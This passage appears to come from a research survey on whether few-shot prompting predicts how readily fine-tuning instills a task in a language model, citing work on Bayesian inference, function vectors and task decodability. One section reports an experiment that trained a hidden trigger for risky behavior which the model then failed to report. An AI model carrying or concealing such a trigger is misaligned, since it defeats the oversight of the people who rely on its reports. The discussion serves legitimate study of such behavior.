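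Joining unrelated examples in a prompt can mislead the model about the task. In a biography, "German" rarely comes just before "Mahatma Gandhi", and this transition may happen to be more probable under the wrong task than under the right one. Xie and colleagues therefore require the evidence inside each example to exceed the most that the joins could mislead the model. If the joins remove *c* bits of evidence per example, the denominator above becomes *d* − *c*, and when *c* is larger than *d*, adding examples makes the model less likely to infer the right task. In some of their experiments, a few examples gave lower accuracy than none, although accuracy could recover as the prompt grew. A poor k-shot score can therefore reflect an awkward prompt format.

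Shots to threshold mixes up the prior and the evidence. A task with a prior of 2⁻²⁰ and 10 bits of evidence per example takes 2 shots, the same as the easy task above. Code length separates the prior from the evidence. Under the averaging formula, the probability of the whole list of correct answers is at least π times its probability under the target task alone. If the inputs carry no evidence about the task, the code length is therefore at most log₂(1/π) bits longer than if the model had known the task from the start, and the excess approaches this limit as the target's weight approaches 1. The limit is 4 bits for the easy task and 20 bits for the other, however informative each example is. An experimenter who wants to estimate the prior should use excess code length, while shots to threshold is closer to what a developer counts in fine-tuning.

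The evidence can also favor the wrong rule. If the rule "give the opposite" splits its probability for "happy" equally between "sad" and "unhappy", the pair "happy: unhappy" is one bit of evidence for "put 'un' in front" over "give the opposite". More pairs of this kind make the unintended rule more probable, even though every answer is a correct antonym.

### If fine-tuning moves the same weights

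Suppose that fine-tuning mostly changes the model's existing prior over tasks. To make the model perform a task without examples in the prompt, training must raise that task's weight from π to more than one half. Prompting must produce the same increase in log-odds, about 4 bits for the first task and 20 for the second. Ranking tasks by this increase therefore gives the same order for both methods, as the prediction requires.

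Some evidence supports the assumption. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) trained models in synthetic settings and examined them with methods such as pruning, which removes parts of a network to see what they do. Fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying capabilities. It typically added a minimal transformation on top, which they call a wrapper, and capabilities that seemed lost returned after a few steps of further training on a task that used them. This suggests that fine-tuning often changes which capabilities a model uses. It doesn't establish that fine-tuning and prompting adjust the same weights over tasks, or that large language models behave like these small ones.

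Even if the assumption holds, covering the same distance need not take a proportional amount of training. A toy model makes the difference visible. Give each task an adjustable number, and let the prior be the softmax of these numbers, which turns them into positive weights that sum to 1. Fine-tuning uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the error. After one example, a gradient descent step changes the number for task *z* by

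η [p(z | example) − p(z)],

where η is the learning rate. With 2 bits of evidence, the task with a prior of 2⁻⁴ goes from a weight of 0.063 to 0.211, so its number rises by 0.148η. The number for the 2⁻²⁰ task rises by about 0.000003η, roughly 50,000 times less. The rarer task needs five times as many shots in the prompt, but at the start of training it is slower by a factor of tens of thousands. The order of the two tasks is still the same.

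The order of difficulty can differ between the two kinds of learning when some tasks provide more evidence per example than others. With 0.2 bits per example, the 2⁻⁴ task needs about 20 shots, twice as many as the 2⁻²⁰ task with 2 bits. But its first training step is about 3,000 times larger, so it would be harder to learn in the prompt and easier to train. Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each step, would shrink these gaps, and real networks have no separate number for each task. Still, the calculation gives a reason to compare tasks whose examples are about equally informative.

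### Tasks with no prior weight

Bayes' rule multiplies a task's prior probability by the likelihood of the examples, so a task with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero however many examples the prompt contains. Both proofs exclude this case. Xie and colleagues assume the prompt's task belongs to the family the model saw in pretraining, and Wies and colleagues assume every task's prior exceeds some positive minimum. When Xie and colleagues tested one of their transformers on five random concepts from outside the pretraining family, in-context learning failed.

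Gradient descent can change what the model computes for a given input, so it can instill a task that a prompt could not select. Parity-20, which Gemma-2 27B learned easily in training but hardly at all from its prompt, may be an example.

For a real model, though, it is hard to say which tasks have zero prior. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some unseen concepts by recombining parts it knows, such as familiar meanings with a familiar operation like copying or reordering. Li and colleagues give a similar explanation of how models handle arbitrary answer tokens. Wies and colleagues acknowledge evidence that models can learn tasks in context that pretraining did not include, and they leave open how to extend their theory to such tasks. *A Framework for Quantifying How Pre-Training and Context Benefit In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzes cases where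 the task in the prompt follows a different distribution from the pretraining data. In a one-layer transformer, it shows that suitable examples can shift the output toward the new task, and it relates performance to context length and the divergence between the two distributions.

Under the Bayesian theory, passing the k-shot test is therefore more informative about fine-tuning than failing it. If a model learns a task from 16 shots that each provide 2 bits of evidence, the task's prior is at least about 2⁻³². The task already exists in the weights, so fine-tuning has a limited amount left to do. If the model fails after 16 shots, the prior could be anything below 2⁻³², including zero. The model might need only four more shots, or fine-tuning might have to build the task from nothing, and the theory can't be used to estimate how long that would take.

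This supports claim (a), that tasks easy to learn in the prompt are quick to fine-tune, but gives almost no support to claim (c), that tasks hard to learn in the prompt are hard to fine-tune. If a model fails to adopt a harmful behavior from 16 examples in the prompt, a developer has learned only that the behavior's prior probability is low.

### In-context learning as hidden gradient descent

The informative half of the test depends on the model succeeding in the prompt only at tasks it already learned in pretraining. If a model can run a general learning procedure on the examples in its prompt, it could also succeed at a task it didn't learn in pretraining. The gradient descent theory proposes such a procedure.

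von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, show how attention could carry it out. Attention is the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions in its input. Suppose we want to fit *y* = *Wx* to *N* examples by minimizing half the mean squared error, starting from *W* = 0. One step of gradient descent gives *W* = (η/*N*) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ, so the prediction for a new input is

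*Wx* = (η/*N*) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x).

The right-hand side is a sum of the earlier answers, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new input. A simplified attention layer computes a sum of the same form. For instance, with the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a learning rate of 0.4, one step gives *W* = 2. The prediction for an input of 3 is 6, whether we update *W* or compute the weighted sum directly.

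Von Oswald and colleagues then trained such a layer on randomly generated regression tasks, a new one each time, and its predictions matched those of one step of gradient descent almost perfectly. They present this as one possible mechanism for a limited part of in-context learning. The match holds for attention without its usual softmax, in models trained only on regression problems. The gradient descent acts on a small linear model that exists only in the activations. A task that is easy for this inner model may not be easy for fine-tuning, which changes the transformer's own weights.

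*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun et al., 2022) makes a stronger claim, describing in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning of the model itself. It shows that attention to the examples, with the softmax removed, has the same effect as adding an update to a weight matrix. If prompting were a form of fine-tuning, the prediction would have more support, because we would expect the two methods to struggle with the same tasks. Failure to learn a task from the prompt would then also suggest that fine-tuning would struggle with it.

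They compared prompting and fine-tuning on six text-classification datasets, using GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. To keep the comparison close, they fine-tuned only the weights that produce attention keys and values, for one pass over the same examples as in the prompt, in the same order. Of the answers that fine-tuning corrected, prompting also got 86% right with the smaller model and 89% with the larger one. Some of this overlap would arise with any two accurate methods. On SST-2, for example, the smaller model classified 92.7% of all reviews correctly with prompting.

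Dai and colleagues also measured whether the two methods change the model's attention outputs in the same direction. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the smaller model averaged 0.19, compared with almost zero for random changes. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found that this score overstated the similarity, because a normalization step meant that even two large random changes could score 0.25. Without that step, the trained model averaged about 0.09 on the five datasets for which they ran a control, and so did a model with random weights, which cannot learn in context. On a corrected measure of changes in attention weights, the trained model averaged 0.22 and the random one 0.15.

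Deutch and colleagues also point out that when a model reads a prompt, each layer depends only on the layers before it, whereas in fine-tuning the update to a layer also depends on the layers after it. When they removed the influence of later layers by training each layer separately, fine-tuning became more similar to in-context learning, but the similarity stayed low.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the mathematical results show what a transformer can do with suitable weights, which ordinary pretraining may not produce. For a model the size of LLaMA-7B, von Oswald and colleagues' construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in some matrices to be zero, and the model's real weights are far less sparse. The order of examples also often has a strong effect on a prompted model, but it has no effect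 on gradient descent over a whole batch, which averages over the examples.

Shen and colleagues then prompted and fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with the same one to eight examples from each of four datasets. The two methods produced clearly different output probabilities, and prompting usually gave better accuracy. Fine-tuning on 8 AG News stories gave 42% accuracy, and reaching 69% took 512 stories. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

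This is good evidence against treating a prompt as equivalent to a fine-tuning run, but it doesn't refute the prediction, since the same tasks can still be hard for two quite different algorithms. Sensitivity to order is also a problem for the simple Bayesian calculation, because multiplying the evidence from independent examples gives the same result in any order. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. Real models follow neither theory exactly. But without an equivalence between the two methods, there is little theoretical reason to expect failure in the prompt to predict failure in training.

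### Comparing the gains in bits

Chlon and Huang's decomposition, which explains why shuffled labels help, can also be used to compare prompting with fine-tuning without a theory of how either works. The gain equals information stored plus prior repair minus decoding loss, whether the model stores the examples as activations computed from its prompt or as changes to its weights.

To see why, let *P* stand for true probabilities, *p* for the model's probabilities after learning and *p*₀ for its probabilities before. For an answer *Q* and stored information *Z*,

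log₂ [p(Q | Z) / p₀(Q)] = log₂ [P(Q | Z) / P(Q)] + log₂ [P(Q) / p₀(Q)] − log₂ [P(Q | Z) / p(Q | Z)].

The true probabilities on the right cancel, so the equation always holds. Averaging its three terms gives the three parts of the decomposition. Suppose an answer is correct 40% of the time in general and 80% of the time given the examples, and the model assigns it a probability of 10% before learning and 40% after. The stored information adds 1 bit, prior repair adds 2 bits, and decoding loss subtracts 1 bit, for a total gain of 2 bits.

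Prior repair depends only on the task and the original model, so it is the same for prompting and fine-tuning. Their scores can therefore also agree without the model learning a rule. For example, if a task has an unusual answer format, both methods have more to gain from correcting the model's expectations about the format.

When all the examples fit in the model's input window, its activations keep everything the examples say about the answer. The prompted model's average gain is then the most that the examples could give, minus its decoding loss. Fine-tuning on the same examples cannot exceed that maximum, so

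average fine-tuning gain − average prompting gain ≤ decoding loss in the prompt.

If fine-tuning beats the prompt by 3 bits per answer, the prompted model failed to use at least 3 bits of available information per answer. Its score was low because it used the examples poorly, not because they were too few or too uninformative to teach the task.

Chlon and Huang found such a gap in GPT-2 using four passages of Shakespeare. Fine-tuning on the four passages saved 0.35 to 0.55 more bits per token on new passages than keeping the four in the prompt, and they attribute the difference to prior repair that the prompted model failed to carry out. But when they tested a small transformer trained specifically to learn regression tasks in context, every fine-tuning schedule they tried made it worse as long as the examples fit its window. They estimated that its decoding loss was only 0.27 to 0.43 bits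 on a block of 16 new examples. When the window could hold only 8 examples, fine-tuning overtook prompting once there were 128 examples to learn from.

Prompting and fine-tuning will rank tasks by gain in the same order if the tasks differ more in how much information their examples provide than in how much of it each method loses. Suppose the examples for three tasks provide 3, 6 and 9 bits. If neither method loses more than 1 bit on any task, both rank the tasks identically. If prompting instead loses 8 bits on the third task, that task has the smallest gain from prompting but still the largest from fine-tuning. The decomposition doesn't give the size of these losses for a particular task. Chlon and Huang's work is a preprint from October 2026, and although anyone can check the equation in a few lines, their comparison of the two methods on language covers only GPT-2. Finding out whether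 decoding loss varies this much in a current model would require fine-tuning it on many tasks, using the same examples that fit in the prompt for each, and comparing the gains task by task.

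## Function vectors and whether their quality predicts fine-tuning

A model that answers badly despite having enough examples in its prompt may have failed to identify the task, or it may have identified the task but performed it badly. Accuracy and code length don't distinguish between these failures because both depend only on the answer. Researchers have therefore looked for a representation of the task in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it reads a prompt. If tasks with a clear representation are also quick to train, the quality of that representation could predict how readily fine-tuning instills a task.

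### Extracting a function vector

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, and Todd and colleagues searched for those that transport a description of the task itself. They used more than 40 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, naming a country's capital and translating a word into French. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect prompts that demonstrate a task *t*, and keep those for which the model ranks the correct answer first. Record each head's output *a* at the last position, just before the answer, and average it over the *n* prompts: *ā*ₜ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *a*(*pᵢ*).
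2. Make a second set of prompts with shuffled outputs.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The head's causal indirect effect is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer *y*: CIE = P(*y* | shuffled prompt, *a* set to *ā*ₜ) − P(*y* | shuffled prompt).
4. Average this effect over all tasks and shuffled prompts, and keep the heads with the highest averages.
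5. For each task, add up the average outputs of the selected heads: *v*ₜ = Σ *ā*ₜ. This sum is the function vector.

For example, after a list of shuffled antonym pairs and the word "tall", a model might give "short" a probability of 5%. If replacing one head's output raises this to 12%, the head's effect on that prompt is 7 percentage points.

Because step 4 averages over tasks, every task uses the same heads. The function vectors for antonyms and for capital cities differ only in what those heads output. Todd and colleagues kept 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and 100 of the 5,120 heads in Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, the selected heads are mostly in the early-middle layers and attend mainly to the example outputs, such as "cold" and "late".

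To test a function vector, they added it to the model's hidden state, the running total that each layer adds to, at the last position of a new prompt. They did this about a third of the way through the model, at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J and layer 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. The new prompt had either no examples or examples with shuffled outputs. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks.

| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
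|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

On 34 further tasks without examples, the vectors gave 46.1% with GPT-J and 74.2% with Llama 2 70B.

These percentages count only queries the model answered correctly with 10 examples in the prompt, so they measure how much of the model's in-context ability the vector restores, not overall accuracy. If a model answers 80% of antonym queries correctly with 10 shots and the vector restores 57.5% of those, the restored answers cover about 46% of all queries. Todd and colleagues report similar results without the filter, but the filter matters when ranking tasks. Suppose a model scores 90% on antonyms and 30% on rhymes with 10 shots, and the vector restores half of each. The two vectors would look equally good, although the model learns antonyms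 far more easily from the prompt.

The vectors also work in text that looks nothing like a list of examples. Given the phrase "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the antonym of *x* within five tokens in 0.3% of cases without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it. Across 20 other prompt formats, adding function vectors raised accuracy without examples from 6.2% to 40.0%. A function vector therefore encodes more than an answer format. It often encodes the kind of word that could be an answer, such as French words for a translation task, but Todd and colleagues found that this information alone doesn't reproduce its effect.

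Adding the vector in a late layer has much less effect. They take this as a sign that the vector triggers further computation in the layers above it, rather than only pushing the output toward certain words. This is a reason to expect a link with fine-tuning, since a strong function vector would be evidence that the later layers already contain the procedure and fine-tuning only has to elicit it.

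A weak function vector is harder to interpret, because the result depends on how the researcher extracts it. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) introduced a simpler method, which takes the whole hidden state at the last position in an intermediate layer and puts it in the same place in a new prompt. Todd and colleagues tried a similar method on GPT-J, adding the average hidden state, and got only 9.5% accuracy without examples, compared with 57.5% for the function vector. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* trains the vector directly, which gives higher accuracy than extracting one from activations. If a developer ranks tasks by the strength of their extracted vectors, the ranking therefore partly reflects how well the extraction method suited each task.

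### Tasks that one vector cannot carry

Some of the weakness comes from the vectors themselves. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes naturally formed task vectors as often weak and mixed with information about the query. After the antonym examples and "tall", the last hidden state reflects both the task and the word "tall". Averaging over many queries should cancel much of the query information, but a vector from a single prompt will contain both. The paper adds a training objective that encourages a model to store the task separately, which doesn't help anyone measuring an existing model.

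There may also be tasks that no single vector can express. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an injected task vector works like one worked example, formed as a weighted combination of the examples in the original prompt. They derive this for the kind of simplified transformer that von Oswald and colleagues studied, which predicts a weighted sum of the earlier answers. With one example (*x*, *y*), the prediction for a new input *x*′ is

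*y* (*x* · *x*′),

so every output is a multiple of the same *y*.

A task that swaps two items shows the limitation. Suppose the input (1, 0) has the output (0, 1), and the input (0, 1) has the output (1, 0). If the two examples are kept separate, the weighted sum gives the right output for each input. Averaging them produces a single example with input (½, ½) and output (½, ½), which gives (¼, ¼) for both inputs. Unequal weights don't help, because the outputs for the two inputs then differ only in size. The swap can therefore be learned from a prompt with two examples, even though no single vector of this kind can represent it.

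Dong and colleagues designed tasks that no such predictor can solve and reported that task vectors also fail on them in practical language models. Injecting several vectors into a few-shot prompt consistently outperformed the standard method.

The antonym results show that the limit, in its simplest form, doesn't apply to large models. Antonyms are also a swap, since "hot" gives "cold" and "cold" gives "hot". Yet GPT-J's antonym vector works on a majority of the queries in most of the natural sentences tested, plausibly because the later layers already have a procedure that handles both directions and the vector only has to trigger it. For an unfamiliar mapping, there would be no such procedure, so the vector would have to contain the mapping itself. Todd and colleagues also found that adding the vectors of two simple tasks sometimes produces a vector for a task that combines them, so the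 whole task need not have appeared in training.

This limits what vector quality can predict. Fine-tuning can change whole weight matrices, so it isn't restricted to one direction, and even LoRA can use as many directions as its rank allows. A developer who found no working vector for an arbitrary two-way code could wrongly conclude that the code would be hard to teach by fine-tuning.

Vectors can also become less distinct as the model sees more examples. *Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation* (2025) tests three order relations: divisibility, less-than on numbers, and less-than on binary strings. In Pythia-2.8B, the task vectors formed separate clusters with up to 30 examples, but the clusters gradually merged as the number of examples grew toward 100. Llama 3's clusters also merged, but faster.

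The separate clusters may be partly an artifact of the prompts. Each cluster came from ten prompts that shared the same examples and differed only in the query, so their activations would be similar even if the model had inferred nothing about the relation. Still, because the clusters merge, a researcher could get opposite impressions of the same task at 20 shots and at 100.

### Reading the task off the activations

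Injecting a vector tests whether it can cause a behavior. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts with the simpler question of whether the model's activations reveal the task. Following the Bayesian account, the paper describes in-context learning in two stages. The model first encodes the latent task in its activations, then decodes that representation by running a suitable procedure on the new input.

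The experiments used 12 tasks in two families of six. In the first family, each example pairs a sentence with its first noun, verb, adjective, adverb, preposition or pronoun, depending on the task, and the model has to infer which part of speech to pick. In the second, each example gives two five-digit binary numbers and the result of applying a logical operator that the prompt doesn't name. The inputs look alike within each family, so the model can tell the tasks apart only by how the outputs relate to the inputs.

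Task decodability measures how well a simple classifier can do the same from the activations:

- For each of the six tasks, record the activations for 100 prompts at one layer, at the position just before the answer.
- For each prompt, find the 10 other prompts with the nearest activations.
- Guess the task by majority vote among those 10.
- The task's decodability is the share of its prompts for which the guess is right.

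If seven of the ten nearest neighbors of an AND prompt are other AND prompts, that prompt counts as a success. A score of 1 means the task can always be identified from the activations, while guessing among six tasks would give about 0.17. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model used in the main experiments, decodability peaked in the middle of the network, at layer 15 of 32 for parts of speech and layer 13 for the operators.

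The score depends on which tasks are compared. AND prompts would be easy to tell from antonym prompts because the former contain digits and the latter contain words. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is meaningful only if the tasks are similar enough to confuse. For a developer, the useful comparison would be between the intended behavior and the behaviors that fine-tuning might instill instead.

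With one example in the prompt, activations for all the tasks overlapped with those for null prompts, which have no underlying task. By ten examples, some tasks, including AND, OR, nouns and pronouns, had formed clear clusters. XOR, XNOR, adjectives and prepositions still overlapped heavily with the null prompts. The model generally scored low on these tasks and gained less from further examples. Han and colleagues suggest that the model learned the clustered tasks better in pretraining, since "and" and "or" are common in ordinary language.

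Higher decodability generally went with higher accuracy. The same trend appeared in Gemma-2 2B, 9B and 27B, in Llama 3.1 70B, and across pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-7B. For Mamba-2 8B, a recurrent model rather than a transformer, the online supplement to *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* describes the relationship as less clear on the operators than on parts of speech.

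Part of such a trend can arise without any difference between tasks. Adding examples and further pretraining each raise both decodability and accuracy, so the two will correlate across shot counts or checkpoints even if the ranking of tasks by decodability is unrelated to their ranking by accuracy. The better evidence for the prediction is that the poorly separated tasks were also the ones with low scores at the same number of shots, though there are only four such tasks, two in each family.

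To test whether the representation causes the answers, Han and colleagues replaced the activations at the peak layer with an average from 100 prompts. The average for the correct task raised accuracy by about 14% on parts of speech and 2% on the operators, while the null average lowered it by about 15% and 6%. The effect was larger for tasks with clearly separated clusters. This makes sense if a poorly encoded task has a poor average, because inserting that average would give the model no new information about the task.

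Decodability can also overstate or understate how well a model has learned a task. In a separate experiment, a small transformer trained from scratch learned three kinds of regression well, but its activations for them overlapped and decodability hardly changed during training. Removing attention heads one at a time showed that performance on all three depended on many of the same heads. The model seems to have used one procedure for all three, which did not require distinguishing between them.

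Naming the operator in the prompt raised both accuracy and decodability, but decodability was high even in the first layers, where the model can hardly have inferred anything. The classifier may have just detected the different wording, and Han and colleagues advise caution about the result for this reason.

### Fine-tuning the early or the late layers

Their fine-tuning experiment comes closest to testing whether decodability predicts the results of training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA, once on only the first ten layers and once on only the last ten. Each model learned one whole family of tasks from 10,000 training samples. The results for the operators with four examples in the prompt were as follows.

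| Layers trained | Accuracy | Task decodability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 0.43 |
| First ten | 90.2% | 0.85 |
| Last ten | 66.3% | unchanged |

On the part-of-speech task, training the first ten layers beat training the last ten by about 37 points. Han and colleagues conclude that the early layers learn to encode the task and that better encoding causes better performance.

The value in the last row is unchanged because training layers 23 to 32 cannot affect the activations at layer 13. The row is therefore a useful control, because any improvement there must have come without better encoding in the middle of the network.

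On one reading of the table, encoding was the main obstacle. Accuracy rose 64 points when training could improve the encoding and 40 points when it could not. The model presumably could apply the operators but often failed to recognize which one the prompt required. If so, a low decodability score would identify tasks that need changes to the early layers, which Han and colleagues recommend fine-tuning when a model fails at encoding.

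The other reading is that low decodability doesn't mean training will be difficult. The 40 points, almost two thirds of the improvement, were possible without changing the middle-layer encoding. Information about the operator must therefore have been available to the later layers, either in directions that the nearest-neighbor test misses or from the examples themselves, which later layers can still attend to. Nearest neighbors depend on the largest differences between activations, so differences in the binary numbers could hide a small but consistent trace of the operator.

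The experiment also doesn't rule out other reasons why training early layers works better. A change in layer 5 passes through 27 more layers before the model answers, while a change in layer 28 passes through four. Training early layers may help because the model can do more computation after the change, and decodability may rise along with accuracy without causing all of the improvement.

The results for individual operators are also mixed. Before training, AND, OR, NAND and NOR had the clearest encodings, and XOR and XNOR were poorly encoded. After the first ten layers were trained, accuracy was near perfect on every operator except XNOR. XNOR supports the idea that poorly encoded tasks are hard to train, but XOR contradicts it. The overall average was 90.2%, so if the other five operators averaged at least 97%, accuracy on XNOR was at most about 56%. That is still far above the 3% expected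 from random guessing on a five-digit answer. If errors on the digits were independent, 56% would mean getting about 89% of them right, so the model had learned a good deal about XNOR too.

One reason XOR and XNOR are hard follows from their definitions and has nothing to do with pretraining.

| Two input digits | AND | NAND | OR | NOR | XOR | XNOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
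| One of each | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

XOR differs from OR only when both digits are 1, and from NAND only when both are 0. XNOR likewise differs from AND and from NOR in only one case each. Each of the other four operators is this close to only one other operator. Any model would therefore confuse XOR and XNOR with other operators more often, which lowers their decodability.

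But a four-shot prompt almost always contains what the model needs to distinguish XOR from OR, so too few examples can't explain the confusion. With random digits, four examples show 20 pairs of digits, and the chance that none is a pair of 1s is only 0.3%. In the earlier decomposition, the low score is mostly decoding loss, and fine-tuning removed nearly all of it for XOR.

These results provide less evidence about the three fine-tuning claims than they appear to in the table. The four well-encoded operators all trained successfully, which is consistent with claim (a), but they all ended near 100%, so we can't tell from the final scores whether the better-encoded ones trained faster. XOR is a weak counterexample to claim (c), that tasks hard to learn in the prompt are hard to fine-tune, because fine-tuning used 10,000 samples and the prompt had only four examples.

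The models also learned something different from what a developer usually wants to instill. Each model trained on six tasks together and, when tested, still had to infer the right one from four examples. Fine-tuning had made it better at in-context learning on that family of tasks. A developer who wants a model that always applies XOR, or always answers honestly, doesn't need it to identify the task from a prompt, so training on one task could succeed without any improvement in decodability.

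A direct test would measure each task's decodability in the original model, then fine-tune a fresh copy on each task and count the training examples it needs to reach 90% with no examples in the prompt. Six operators would be too few for a reliable answer, since a rank correlation over six tasks must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Pooling the operators with the parts of speech wouldn't help, because each task's decodability score depends on the other tasks in its family.

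### Whether fine-tuning writes a similar vector

A function vector makes a model do a task without examples in the prompt, as does fine-tuning on that task. If fine-tuning worked by storing such a vector in the weights, in-context learning and fine-tuning would be much more closely linked. Some experiments suggest that fine-tuning can do something similar.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied cases in which fine-tuned models generalize surprisingly far beyond their training data. For example, they trained Gemma 3 12B on the distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities, then tested whether it could identify the unnamed city as Tokyo. In another task, the model learned to choose the risky option in a range of scenarios, with no option labeled as risky, and then had to describe its own attitude to risk.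 In a third, it learned from the inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name and then had to describe the function.

LoRA adds a correction to a layer's output that is proportional to *BAx*, where *x* is the input to the trained matrix and *A* and *B* are the small matrices that training adjusts. The correction's direction generally changes with *x*, and at the rank of 64 that Wang and colleagues used, it could vary along 64 independent directions. They trained LoRA on a single layer and recorded the correction at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. The cosine similarity was close to 1 or −1 for almost all 780 pairs of corrections, so the corrections lay roughly along one of the 64 possible directions, even on text unrelated to the task.

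A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's activations to change its behavior. Wang and colleagues extracted one from the LoRA corrections and added it to the original model. On the function task, this reproduced much of the effect in early layers, though less reliably and with worse generalization than LoRA. Steering vectors they trained from scratch generalized as well as LoRA or better on the three tasks above. For a model trained to make safe choices, projecting the extracted vector onto the vocabulary gave words such as "cautious" and "lowering", along with words for reduction in several other languages.

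They suggest that the original model already represents the relevant concept and has circuits that use it for many purposes, and that training finds a vector that activates this representation, which improves the behavior both on the training task and elsewhere. This would explain how fine-tuning can be fast and faithful when the model already has the concept. A function vector has a similar effect when the model is prompted.

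But having the concept doesn't guarantee that training will use it. Gemma surely had a representation of Tokyo whether Wang and colleagues trained LoRA on one layer or on all of them. Yet when they trained all the layers, which gives the model more ways to fit the data, it hardly generalized on the city and function tasks. They suspect that training a single layer worked better because it avoided overfitting. The constant-vector result also comes from single-layer training, at the layer that performed best for each task. It shows that fine-tuning can amount to adding a constant vector, but ordinary fine-tuning may do something else.

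A simple internal change can fit the training behavior without producing wider generalization, as a task with a hidden trigger shows. Wang and colleagues trained a model to take risks when a certain phrase appeared and to play safe otherwise, then tested whether it would report having such a trigger. Adding a vector at the same position every time was enough to produce the conditional behavior, with almost perfect accuracy on new examples like those in training. They offer some evidence that the vector works by changing what the last token attends to, so that the token picks up a signal only when the phrase is present. But neither the vector nor LoRA made the model report the trigger, and both scored below the original model on that test.

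Training a steering vector can also help estimate how much new ability fine-tuning has to add. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), steering vectors trained with reinforcement learning improved mathematical reasoning about as much as full fine-tuning for nearly all combinations of model and dataset, and sometimes more. Where a gap remained, LoRA usually closed it. The paper interprets this result by assuming that a steering vector can only amplify features the model already has. If so, when a vector matches full fine-tuning on a task, the model already had the ability it needed. The assumption is hard to verify, because the trigger experiment shows that one added vector can produce fairly complicated behavior.

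None of these experiments compares the function vector from a prompt with the vector that training produces for the same task. Measuring the angle between the two would not be enough, because they could be almost perpendicular and still trigger the same behavior. When Wang and colleagues trained vectors for the same function with different random seeds, the vectors pointed in clearly different directions. They also had little similarity to the obvious candidate, the difference between the activations for the function's real name and those for its made-up one, although adding that difference in early layers worked well too.

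It would be more informative to add the function vector to a model, fine-tune that model on the task, and count how many fewer examples it needs than the original model. If the vector saves many examples on tasks that are easy to learn in context and few on others, the prompt and the training rely on the same existing procedures. If it saves few examples on any task, fine-tuning is probably learning the task in some other way, and the quality of the function vector would be a poor predictor of how readily fine-tuning works.

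## Tests across models: do few-shot scores show which model will fine-tune better?

Much of the evidence on forecasting fine-tuning compares several models on one task, rather than several tasks in one model. Developers have reason to compare models because pretraining produces many checkpoints and fine-tuning all of them takes a lot of compute. A few prompts would be a quicker way to find the most promising one. The obvious measure to use is the few-shot score, which is a model's accuracy on a task when the prompt includes a few examples.

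### Fifty variants of one small model

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested this on 50 variants of a model with 1 billion parameters. They trained each variant on 100 billion tokens, changing the training objective, the learning rate, the mix of sources or the filtering of the text. Then they fine-tuned every variant on three groups of tasks:

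- commonsense reasoning: five datasets, mostly with a few possible answers to choose from
- retrieval-augmented question answering: four datasets, where each question comes with a retrieved document that may contain the answer
- closed-book question answering: two datasets, where the model has to answer from memory

Fifty models form 1,225 pairs. For each pair, Zeng and colleagues checked whether the model with the better score before fine-tuning also did better afterwards. Guessing would be right half the time. If a score orders a share *a* of the pairs correctly and there are no ties, Kendall's rank correlation is τ = 2*a* − 1, so ordering 75% of pairs correctly corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

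| Score before fine-tuning | Commonsense | Retrieval-augmented | Closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on next tokens | 33.2% | 38.0% | 35.4% |
| Perplexity on hidden spans | 70.3% | 62.2% | 60.9% |
| Few-shot, commonsense | 57.3% | 56.9% | 52.5% |
| Few-shot, retrieval-augmented | 69.6% | 76.6% | 70.4% |
| Few-shot, closed-book | 43.7% | 44.7% | 46.7% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Across models of different sizes, lower perplexity usually goes with better fine-tuning results. But among these models of equal size, standard perplexity predicted fine-tuning results worse than a coin toss would. For example, one variant trained to fill in hidden spans of text instead of predicting the next token had the worst next-token perplexity of all 50, about 3.3, but the best commonsense score after fine-tuning, 75.4%. The three variants with the best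 perplexity, about 2.5, scored near 70%.

### Why a retrieval test predicts closed-book answers

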